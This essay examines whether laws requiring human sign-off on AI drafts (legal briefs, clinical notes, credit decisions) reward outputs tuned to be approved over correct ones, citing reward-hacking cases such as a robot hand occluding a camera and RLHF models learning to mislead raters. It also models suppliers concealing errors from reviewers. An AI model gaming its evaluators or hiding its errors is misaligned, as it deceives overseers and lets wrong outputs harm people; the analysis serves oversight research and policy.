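# When legally required human sign-off rewards AI outputs built to be approved

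## What a required sign-off is, and how it could reward approval over correctness

AI systems now draft radiology reports, court filings, police reports, credit assessments and hospital notes. For many of these uses, a law, regulation or professional rule requires a named person to approve the draft before it takes effect. Such a rule is a required sign-off, and the person who must approve the draft, such as a doctor, loan officer or lawyer, is the reviewer. For example, *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes a model rule, in force since June 2026, that judges in New York's courts may adopt. Under that rule, a lawyer who files a brief written with AI must review it carefully, and the lawyer's signature certifies that review.

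A required sign-off is meant to catch errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce an AI system's risks, in which people monitor its outputs and intervene when needed. A sign-off is a narrow form of oversight in which a reviewer looks at one output and either lets it through or overrides it by rejecting or changing it. But the supplier, meaning whoever builds, tunes or sells the system, may gain each time an output goes through, whether the output is right or the reviewer missed what was wrong with it.

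Approvability is how likely an output is to be approved, whether or not it is correct. A tidy letter with the wrong date may well be more approvable than an accurate letter full of typos.

A false approval is the approval of a wrong output. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a study of AI-drafted notes for patients leaving hospital, gives an ordinary example. One of the 50 audited drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the passage, but the least experienced left it in.

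Approval is informative when reviewers are much more likely to approve correct outputs than wrong ones. A bookkeeper who checks each invoice against the receipts gives informative approval, but one who only glances at the letterhead approves right and wrong totals at the same rate, so the accountant learns nothing from the sign-off. How informative approval is depends on how often reviewers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, two rates that Williams names. It can be measured by dividing the approval rate for correct outputs by the approval rate for wrong ones. A ratio of 10 means that approval multiplies the odds that an output is correct by 10, while a ratio of 1 means that approval doesn't change the odds.

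Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then fit a "reward model" to people's preferences between outputs, and finally adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model.

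Reward hacking is scoring well on the training measure without doing what the designers wanted it to capture. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was being trained to grasp objects. It instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it looked like it was grasping the object to the people judging the video.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it in medical diagnosis and other settings. The European Union's AI Act mentions it by name, and Laux and Ruschemeier have examined the legal effects of naming it.

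### The chain of claims

The worry about required sign-off is that it combines automation bias in the reviewer with reward hacking in the system being trained. The law requires a person to approve outputs before they can be used, so the supplier's success depends on getting them approved. Reviewers catch some errors more easily than others, so flawed outputs are more likely to be approved when their errors are hard to see. Whatever process makes or chooses the outputs then yields more of that kind.

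A sign-off law does not by itself reward approval over correctness, because it does not settle how a hospital pays for its software or which figures the software company tracks. If the hospital paid according to how many diagnoses later proved right, the company would be rewarded for correctness. But approval is much easier to count, because the sign-off itself can leave a record for every output, while finding out whether an output was correct takes a second investigation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that developers already often evaluate AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) by task completion, how often users disapprove, and other traces of user behaviour.

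The step about uneven errors has more support. Williams divides the mistakes in AI-drafted legal work into those present in the text, such as an invented citation or a misquoted source, and those of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the draft leaves out. A reader can check a citation against a database, but nothing on the page points to a missing precedent, so finding it means redoing the research that the tool was there to do. Williams argues this from the nature of the task and does not measure it. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a measurement consistent with this argument, although its reviewers were AI systems and people may differ. Of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, the systems together caught 93, and all seven they missed were deletions. An omission is also not always a mistake worth catching. In the emergency department audit, the researchers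 looked up six items that the AI drafts had left out and found that doctors writing by hand had left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive a model's outputs were. They found that people preferred the more assertive outputs and that assertiveness distorted people's judgement of the errors in them. An error stated confidently is therefore easier to miss and more likely to be preferred than the same error stated with a hedge.

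Mitchell and colleagues describe nearly the whole chain. They argue that a tired overseer approves quickly and accepts any fluent rationale. If developers then count those approvals as success, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer even less careful. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever the thing measured (approval) differs from the thing intended (well-checked, correct action). Their position paper is about the users of AI agents, and it presents this loop as a possibility, not as something observed in a deployed system. The loop does not depend on any law, but a legal requirement would extend its reach, since no output could take effect without sign-off.

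### Four situations that look alike from outside

A wrong output with a signature under it may have got there in several ways, and the remedies differ.

A developer may train a model on approvals, either the reviewers' own decisions or ratings that resemble them. OpenAI's robot is the simplest example. Its training reinforced whatever the evaluators liked, and they could not judge depth from the camera angle, so the robot learned to hover its hand in front of the lens, which no engineer wanted. The engineers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so the evaluators could judge depth. Placing a real case in this category requires evidence that the model was trained on approvals or something like them.

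Selection can also happen without training on approvals. A company might test two versions of its drafting tool and release the one whose drafts users accept more often. A hospital might try three products and buy the one its doctors correct least. Both choices seem sensible, and both select outputs by how reviewers respond to them.

In deliberate steering, by contrast, the supplier cares which answer the reviewer approves. A supplier that earns more when the reviewer agrees to a particular treatment or refusal can shape the wording, the default or the order of the options to get that answer approved. The proof of such steering is in contracts, payments and design documents. A high approval rate alone proves little, since an honest and accurate system would also have one.

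In other cases, reviewers simply miss errors, without any sign that the system was selected to win approval. The doctor who left in the splint appears to be one such case, since nothing in the study suggests that anyone had chosen or trained the system for drafts that doctors would let pass. Most of the research that Green (2021) reviews in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* also belongs here. Green concludes that the vast majority of research finds people unable to oversee algorithms reliably. The finding is serious for sign-off rules, and would hold even if no supplier ever learned which outputs had passed. It shows that hard-to-see errors can get through review. Whether anything makes them more likely to get through is a separate question, and a case bears on it only if some process uses approval to select or shape outputs.

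### Two systems and one buyer: an invented example

Suppose a firm tries two drafting systems on 1,000 cases each, with the same reviewer (all numbers here are invented). System A produces 900 correct drafts and 100 wrong ones. The reviewer approves 98% of the correct drafts and 40% of the wrong ones. System B produces 880 correct drafts and 120 wrong ones, but its errors are harder to spot, so the reviewer approves 80% of the wrong drafts and still 98% of the correct ones.

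| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 900 | 880 |
| Wrong drafts | 100 | 120 |
| Correct drafts approved | 882 | about 862 |
| Wrong drafts approved | 40 | 96 |
| All drafts approved | 922 | about 958 |
| Drafts sent back | 78 | about 42 |

A buyer who compares acceptance rates picks B. So does a manager who wants to save the reviewer's time, because the reviewer sends back B's drafts about half as often as A's. But one in ten of B's approved drafts is wrong, compared with about one in 23 of A's. The buyer can't see this in the acceptance figures, because nobody checks the drafts after approval.

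*Signal detection theory*, which *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies to people working with AI advice, separates a judge's sensitivity (how well the judge tells one kind of case from the other) from the criterion (how much evidence the judge demands before deciding). The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two approval rates on the scale of a normal curve. For this reviewer, it is about 2.3 with A's drafts and about 1.2 with B's. The reviewer works the same way with both, but B's drafts make the two kinds of case much harder to tell apart.

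If B's wrong drafts kept passing at 80%, B could fall to about 678 correct drafts in 1,000 before its acceptance rate dropped below A's and the buyer noticed. About 258 wrong drafts would then go out with a signature. The supplier can raise the chance that one of A's wrong drafts is approved from 40% to 98% either by correcting the error or by hiding it so well that the draft looks correct. If only acceptance counts, the supplier gains the same either way and will tend to choose whichever is cheaper.

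### When approval and correctness part ways

One objection is that approvability and correctness usually rise together, because reviewers are mostly trained people who catch mistakes, and the simplest way to get a draft past them is to get it right. The example partly supports this. Let *q* be the share of drafts that are correct, *a* the approval rate for correct drafts and *f* the approval rate for wrong ones. The overall approval rate is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*f*. If two systems have the same *a* and the same *f*, and *a* is larger than *f*, the system with more correct drafts always has the higher approval rate. If reviewers approved 40% of System B's wrong drafts, as they do System A's, B would get only about 910 approvals, fewer than A. B overtakes A once reviewers approve about half of its wrong drafts.

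Experience with RLHF also supports the objection, since training on what people like has, on the whole, made models better. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, credits RLHF with significantly improving the helpfulness and truthfulness of language models. Lambert adds that learning from preferences also improves mathematical reasoning and coding.

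Still, two things that correlate in ordinary conditions can stop correlating when one of them is optimised. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. A stand-in measure counts as reasonable if it correlates with the true goal across the behaviour of some starting system, and as hacked if optimising it serves the true goal worse than the starting system did. In one of the paper's simulations, of road traffic, the stand-in is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. When people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter commutes. When the researchers trained a system hard on speed alone, that correlation broke down and commutes got worse than before. The same thing happened in their simulations of pandemic control and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF.

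The problem is hard to rule out by choosing a better stand-in. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that, trivial cases aside, if a system could follow any policy, every stand-in can be improved in some way that harms the true goal. The proof doesn't establish how likely that harm is. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that a penalty for straying too far from the starting system can guarantee an improvement in the true goal. Mild selection for approval may therefore help even where strong selection does harm, and the objection is probably right about a fair number of real products.

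The evidence that sign-off rewards approval over correctness would be a rise in approvals, including false ones, while correctness stays flat. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report this pattern from rating experiments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. A sign-off rule should be judged by the wrong outputs that take effect, since they cause the harm, and their number can rise while the system's accuracy stays the same. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, read strictly, would miss this harm because it requires performance on the true goal, here correctness, to get worse.

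A rise in false approvals is, by itself, weak evidence that the outputs have changed. Reviewers who tire or lose their skills, as Mitchell and colleagues expect, would let more errors through even if the outputs stayed the same. A fair test would show the same reviewers older and newer outputs without telling them which is which, and have someone else establish what was correct. For legal AI, at least, part of what this test needs is missing. Williams finds that existing studies measure how often particular tools fail, but not how likely a reader is to catch the failure.

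## What the laws ask of the person who signs

Laws on human review rarely state how many wrong outputs a reviewer has to catch. They set conditions that are easier for an outsider to check. Some require that a capable person be able to oversee the system. Others depend on whether a person really took part in the decision. A third group, which predates today's AI, holds the signatory responsible for the document's contents. These differences matter when AI outputs are built to be approved, because the kind of rule helps determine who bears the consequences if an approved output is wrong.

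### A capable person oversees the system

The EU's AI Act sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the Act's rule on human oversight, as amended to July 2026. The main duty falls on the "provider", usually the supplier, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, then assigns people to oversee it.

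On automation bias, Article 14 requires only that the provider enable overseers "to remain aware" of it, and people can know about a bias and still have it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Article 14 doesn't cap the share of wrong outputs that overseers may let through, or expressly oblige anyone to measure it, though a regulator might read a duty to measure it into the word "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests that range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. Finding out whether people who read the manual's paragraph on automation bias reject more of the wrong outputs takes an experiment,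 since a checklist can confirm only that the paragraph is there.

For most high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to step in, but not that anyone approve an output before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. In that case, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each of them would wrongly confirm 40% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 16%. In practice the figure would probably be higher, because a false match tends to involve two people who look alike, and a face that fools one checker will often fool the other. Green reports that London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. EU or national law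 can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new dates for the high-risk rules, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The omnibus, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets the Commission limit particular duties, including those in Articles 14 and 15, for AI in some regulated products where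 product law protects people at least as well.

### A person takes part in the decision

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, a human reviewer's involvement can affect whether a restriction applies at all. Article 22 gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If a bank's software refuses a loan by itself, Article 22 applies. If a loan officer makes the decision after reading the software's recommendation, it may not, though the EU's Court of Justice made the article harder to avoid in this way in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores.

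Green considers this kind of rule the most clearly flawed, because on a literal reading any nominal human involvement avoids it. An organisation therefore has a reason to add a reviewer who approves everything. European data protection authorities say the involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 in a separate package of amendments. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that a draft compromise among the member states appears to have removed the change.

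The UK has put the stricter test into statute. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should be trained to understand the system and its limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before it affects anyone. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. This reasoning makes sense for deciding which decisions count as automated, but it is less clearly right for catching errors, since a reviewer who must look at all 1,000 cases has less time for each than one who examines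 50 closely. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) has written a similar test into its rules on automated decisions, which apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Under the conditions for human involvement quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft would also have covered a score that a human reviewer used as a primary factor in a significant decision. After broad criticism the agency narrowed the definition, so a business can now rely heavily on a score and stay outside the rules if its reviewer meets the conditions. The National Law Review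 describes this as a way to avoid burdensome compliance work. It also expects relatively senior staff to do the reviewing. Their time is expensive, so a business has a reason to buy software whose outputs take little of it.

How much an organisation gains by adding a nominal reviewer depends on what the law demands of fully automated decisions. In California, the reviewer lets the business avoid all of these duties. In the UK, the gain has been smaller since February 2026, when a more permissive regime with safeguards replaced a general prohibition with narrow exceptions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). A UK company can now often automate a decision openly if it tells people about it, lets them contest it and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

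All these tests concern the reviewer's powers and conduct, so a reviewer can pass them all and still approve most of the wrong outputs, if those outputs look right. Some regulators have tried to assess results by the rate of agreement. Green notes that European and UK authorities warn in guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. The useful figure is how often reviewers agree with the system when it is wrong, not the overall rate, because a reviewer should nearly always agree with a system that is nearly always right. An organisation that needs some disagreement on record can also get it from trivial corrections.

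### The signatory vouches for the content

The older signature duties make a named person answer for a document or product, however it was made. In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every pleading and motion. By presenting the paper to the court, the lawyer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to get it. A court can sanction a lawyer who breaks the rule, which puts the lawyer's money and reputation at risk. The lawyer doesn't have to guarantee that everything is correct, since a careful inquiry can still miss something.

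Litigation adds a check that most sign-offs lack, because the lawyer's opponent gains by exposing mistakes. The opponent is fairly likely to catch an invented case, but has no reason to point out a good argument that the brief left out. Omissions are also the errors Williams expects a reader of the draft to miss.

Engineers in the United States work under a stricter standard. State licensing laws generally allow a professional engineer to seal plans only after having "responsible charge" of the work, which the profession's model law defines as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that an engineer who had no part in the design does not meet this standard by reviewing and correcting finished drawings. On that view, an engineer who approves finished drawings from an AI system would not meet the standard, however carefully they read them.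 A drawing that merely looks right has less of an advantage under this standard, because the engineer has to know the choices behind it. But that involvement also takes up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue or misleading statement of material fact, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. Because they cannot check every transaction themselves, they also take responsibility for the internal controls that produce the figures. They must have evaluated those controls within the previous 90 days, and they must tell the auditors about significant weaknesses and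 about any fraud by people with a significant role in the controls. An equivalent rule for an AI drafting tool would require the reviewer, or the reviewer's employer, to certify each quarter how well the review process had worked.

The release of medicines in the EU relies least on how the product looks. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a manufacturer must have a Qualified Person, someone with prescribed scientific training and experience, who certifies in a register that each batch meets the legal requirements and the terms of the medicine's authorisation. A tablet with half the intended dose can look exactly like a correct one, so the certificate rests on production records and laboratory tests of what the batch contains. Making a weak tablet look better doesn't help a manufacturer get it certified, because the test measures the dose. The comparison with AI has limits, because a factory makes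 thousands of tablets to one specification and a laboratory can destroy a sample to test it, while every legal brief or hospital note is different. Many AI drafts have no test as quick or decisive as a chemical assay.

### When a clinician's review replaces device regulation

US law on clinical software directly rewards suppliers for keeping a reviewer involved. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Exempt software may display or analyse medical information and recommend ways to prevent, diagnose or treat a condition, but it must let the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that the professional is not meant to rely mainly on it. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment. Software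 that looks for tumours in scans therefore remains a medical device even when a radiologist checks every result.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* in January 2026. The FDA recommends that the supplier explain in plain language how the algorithm works, and also describe the software's purpose, the patients it suits, the information it uses, and the data and validation studies that support it. The software should also flag missing or unusual patient data. Software used for urgent decisions may not qualify for the exemption from the device rules, because a clinician may have no time to review its output. The 2026 revision relaxed the policy on software that offers one recommendation instead of a list. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is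 clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Whether this rewards real reviewability depends on what a clinician can do with the information. A tool might recommend a lower dose of a drug. One version shows the patient's kidney test result, the cut-off and the guideline it comes from. A doctor can compare the numbers and look up the guideline, and so can find an error in any of them. Another version displays a fluent paragraph saying that the dose suits the patient's age and kidney function. The doctor can agree with the paragraph but has little to check it against, and if a language model wrote it, it may not describe how the software reached the recommendation. On a strict reading, only the first version qualifies, and the FDA's request for validation results makes it harder to qualify with fluent prose alone.

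Still, the condition concerns what the supplier discloses and intends. The supplier doesn't have to show that clinicians reject more wrong recommendations when they see the explanation. Exempt software also needs no FDA clearance before sale, so the supplier makes the first judgement about whether it qualifies. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, including one in which the explanations had no connection to how the algorithm worked. The exemption therefore encourages suppliers to show their reasons, but it can also reward explanations that are merely plausible. Researchers could test whether an explanation helps clinicians catch errors or only persuades them by giving them wrong recommendations with and without it and counting how many they approve in each case.

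### Green's survey and the EDPS's list of mistaken assumptions

Green collected 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. To find them, Green searched for recent AI and privacy legislation, read academic and news coverage, and looked for documents from the tools' vendors and managers. Green classed 20 documents as mainly restricting "solely" automated decisions, 14 as mainly stressing human discretion, and seven as mainly calling for "meaningful" human input. These counts don't represent laws worldwide, since a quarter of the documents concern tools that Green chose because they were controversial.

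The first flaw Green identifies is that the policies assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack. Overriding the algorithm often makes matters worse. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently detained defendants despite recommendations to release them, and judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. But an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of its errors. Green also sees promise in asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Much of the evidence comes from people judging predictions that can't be checked at the time, such as the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Checking a quotation against its source is easier, so the failure rates may not carry over to AI drafts.

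Green's other objection is that oversight policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and shift the blame to the people who operate them. Detroit police arrested a man based on a wrong facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If the reviewer takes the blame for a false approval, the supplier has less reason to pay to remove errors that reviewers miss. Such an incentive would support the concern that required sign-off rewards outputs built to be approved, but the Detroit case doesn't show that anyone tuned the system to win approval.

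As a replacement, Green proposes "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and give evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. This would supply the missing evidence about human oversight before anyone relied on the reviewer. But it would also add another sign-off, and an agency or its supplier could write the justification to persuade. The proposal is for governments, so a private hospital or law firm would need a different arrangement. Evidence about one version of a system would also go out of date when the supplier retrained it.

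The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, reached a similar view of oversight in September 2025. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists assumptions it considers mistaken, including that a system will hand unusual cases over to a person, that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, and that human and machine together do better than either alone. The most relevant here is the assumption that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it. When operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to presume that the system is effectively acting alone and to design the oversight accordingly.

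Another mistaken assumption is that reviewers have the authority they need. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used an algorithm to standardise students' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The EDPS supports its list with cases like this one, not a systematic review, and states that it offers no legal interpretation. Its advice also partly conflicts with Green's evidence. It recommends giving operators confidence scores and a clear rationale for each output, but Green's studies suggest that a rationale can make a wrong output more convincing.

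### Do these laws ignore what the system was tuned for?

The AI Act's requirements extend beyond the reviewer to what the supplier trained or tuned the system to achieve. Article 14 already governs design, and the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and keep it throughout their life. The provider must state the accuracy level and the measures behind it in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists the technical documents a provider must prepare, requires a description of "what the system is designed to optimise for". A regulator who found "acceptance by users" in that description would have good reason to ask questions. The provider must also explain why its performance measures are appropriate and how it will evaluate the system after release.

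An accuracy duty limits the damage but doesn't remove the incentive. In the invented example from the previous section, System B's wrong drafts passed review 80% of the time, compared with 40% for System A's. If a regulator required 85% accuracy, B could no longer fall to 678 correct drafts in 1,000, but with 850 correct, 120 of its wrong drafts would still be signed, three times as many as A's. Even if B matched A's 90% accuracy, 80 of its wrong drafts would be signed, compared with 40 of A's.

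Article 15's rule on feedback loops comes closer to the problem. If a system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. A drafting tool that learns from its own approved drafts, including the wrong ones, might well fall under this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a supplier who collects approval data for a year and uses it to train the next version, and it is unlikely to cover a hospital that buys whichever product its doctors correct least.

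Article 14 may offer the better argument against such a supplier. If tuning a system for acceptance has made its errors harder for reviewers to see, then arguably people can no longer oversee it "effectively", and the provider has broken its duty to design the system so that they can. Proving this would require data on false approvals, which the Act does not clearly oblige anyone to collect, and no authority can enforce the duty before December 2027.

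The charge is stronger outside the high-risk category and outside the EU. Rule 11 applies to the lawyer but not to the company that made the drafting tool. In California, the rules on automated decisions do not cover software if its reviewer meets the three conditions. The clinical software exemption goes furthest, because it replaces a check on the product with human review. A company selling software that reads scans must satisfy the FDA as a device maker even if a radiologist checks the results, whereas a company selling exempt advice software does not have to prove its accuracy to the FDA before sale, on the ground that a clinician can review the advice.

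## What economic models predict about reviewers and the outputs they see

The laws on human review don't determine how self-interested reviewers and suppliers will behave. Economists have modelled similar relationships, such as those between prosecutors and judges or between drug companies and regulators. Their models suggest that even a fully rational reviewer can approve many wrong outputs, and that a reviewer with other demands on their time may stop checking as the system improves.

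### Persuading a rational reviewer

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study how far one person can steer another's decision by choosing what information the other receives. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants the right verdict. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report the results of the investigation honestly but can choose which tests to run and which witnesses to call. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can raise that to at most 60% by designing the investigation to produce convictions, even though the judge knows how it was designed.

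The same model fits a supplier and a reviewer. Suppose that 30 of every 100 drafts are correct, and that the reviewer approves any draft with at least a 50% chance of being correct. With no other information, the reviewer rejects them all. Now suppose the supplier's system marks each draft "ready" or "not ready", and the reviewer knows how the marks work. The supplier gets the most approvals by marking all 30 correct drafts "ready", along with 30 of the 70 wrong ones. A draft marked "ready" then has exactly a 50% chance of being correct, so the reviewer approves all 60, including the 30 wrong ones.

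The reviewer gains nothing from the marks. A reviewer who rejects everything is right about 70 drafts. One who follows the marks is also right about 70, made up of 30 of the 60 approved drafts and all 40 rejected ones. With honest marking, the reviewer could have been right about all 100.

In general, let *p* be the share of drafts that are correct and *t* the lowest chance of correctness at which the reviewer approves. The supplier can get up to min(1, *p*/*t*) of the drafts approved. A rational reviewer approves a group of drafts only if at least a share *t* of them are correct, and only a share *p* of all drafts are correct, so the approved share cannot exceed *p*/*t*. The threshold *t* depends on how the harm of a false approval compares with the benefit of a correct one. If the harm is four times the benefit, *t* is 0.8.

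If the system is better, with *p* = 0.9, a reviewer with *t* = 0.8 approves everything even without marks. The supplier then gets the most approvals by revealing nothing about which drafts are wrong, because any warning strong enough to change the reviewer's mind would lose an approval. All 100 drafts are approved, including the ten wrong ones, so approval gives no information about whether a draft is correct. The supplier doesn't have to deceive anyone, but it has no reason to help the reviewer find the ten errors. This case is probably closer to commercial drafting tools, which are right most of the time.

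The supplier also stops gaining from greater accuracy once it reaches the threshold. With *t* at 0.8, each extra correct draft brings 1.25 more approvals if the supplier is below 80% accuracy, but none if it is above. Raising the threshold restores the incentive. If heavier penalties for false approvals moved *t* to 0.95, the supplier with 90 correct drafts would have to flag some errors to get anything approved. About 95 drafts would then be approved, about five of them wrong instead of ten. Sanctions like those under Rule 11 could therefore reduce false approvals even if lawyers became no better at spotting mistakes.

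### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The model assumes that the supplier controls all the information about the drafts and commits in advance to a policy on what to reveal. Kamenica and Gentzkow call the commitment assumption strong but reasonable where law or procedure enforces it. American prosecutors, for example, must disclose evidence that favours the accused. Software also partly commits its supplier, since it applies the same rules to every case until the next update. But the model also requires the reviewer to know those rules, and few users of a drafting tool do.

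A supplier that cannot commit can gain no more than the model predicts, so Kamenica and Gentzkow describe their result as an upper bound. That bound holds only for rational reviewers. A reviewer who wrongly believes that "ready" means "correct" might approve drafts that are mostly wrong and end up worse off than if they had rejected everything.

To keep quiet about errors deliberately, the supplier must also be able to find them, and its tests may miss many of the errors language models make. Selection for approval can avoid this limit because it favours outputs that pass, even if nobody knows which are wrong. Theorists have found related effects in RLHF when raters see only part of what a model did.

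The reviewer's own inspection weakens the supplier's position. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the judge would benefit from even a little extra evidence after a finding of guilt, because the judge is exactly on the borderline between convicting and acquitting. Suppose the reviewer of the 30%-correct system catches 40% of wrong drafts by reading them and never rejects a correct one. Of the 30 wrong drafts marked "ready", the reviewer catches 12, so 18 go through.

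A supplier who knows about the inspection can respond by marking 50 wrong drafts "ready" instead of 30. The reviewer catches 20 of them, so 60 drafts still go through, half of them wrong. Inspection reduces this supplier's approvals only when it catches more than four in seven wrong drafts, because by then the supplier is already marking all 70 wrong drafts "ready". If the reviewer catches 70% of them, 51 drafts go through and 21 of those are wrong.

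With the 90%-correct system, inspection reduces false approvals immediately, because the supplier already reveals nothing and can't respond by revealing less. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors cuts false approvals from ten to six per 100 outputs. The supplier can still respond by making the errors harder to catch.

### Drug approval as the nearest application

Henry and Ottaviani's *Research and the Approval Process* (2019) applies similar reasoning to medicines. In its model, a drug company pays for trials to persuade a regulator, and it profits from approval whether or not the drug works. The results are public, but the company decides when to stop testing. If it can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it applies as soon as the evidence is just good enough for the regulator to accept. As the cost of testing and the loss from delay shrink to zero, this outcome converges to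 Kamenica and Gentzkow's, in which the regulator approves all the good drugs but also too many harmful ones. A regulator that commits to a standard of evidence before the research starts would instead learn the truth about every drug and make no mistakes.

Costs and delays largely overturn that ranking. The company pays for research that the regulator uses for free, so it abandons some good drugs too early, and a demanding regulator makes this worse. When trials are expensive enough, society can be better off leaving more control with the company. Henry and Ottaviani also find that a regulator who can commit to a standard in advance should set it lower than the one it would apply case by case. The company then does more research, and both it and the regulator benefit.

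The closest equivalent for AI drafts would be a hospital stating, before it buys a system, what evidence must accompany each draft. The hospital can bargain over this in a way that a doctor reviewing one draft at a time cannot. But if the demands are too expensive for the supplier to meet, it may withdraw useful functions along with bad ones. The analogy is loose, because a regulator makes one decision based on a large body of trial data, while a reviewer makes thousands of small decisions with little evidence for each.

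### When checking is worth the reviewer's time

So far, inspection has cost the reviewer nothing. In practice it takes time, and a reviewer who weighs only their own costs and benefits will check a draft only if

error rate × chance of catching an error × loss the reviewer bears > cost of checking.

Suppose 2% of drafts are wrong, a check catches 70% of errors, each false approval costs the reviewer $500, and a check takes $5 worth of time. The expected benefit of a check is 0.02 × 0.7 × $500 = $7, so checking is worthwhile. If the supplier halves the error rate to 1%, the benefit falls to $3.50 and checking is no longer worthwhile. The break-even error rate is about 1.4%.

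In 1,000 drafts, the 2% system makes 20 errors, of which the reviewer catches 14 and misses six. The 1% system makes ten errors, which all go through unchecked. More wrong outputs therefore take effect with the more accurate system. Without checks, its error rate would have to be below 0.6% to do better than the 2% system with checks.

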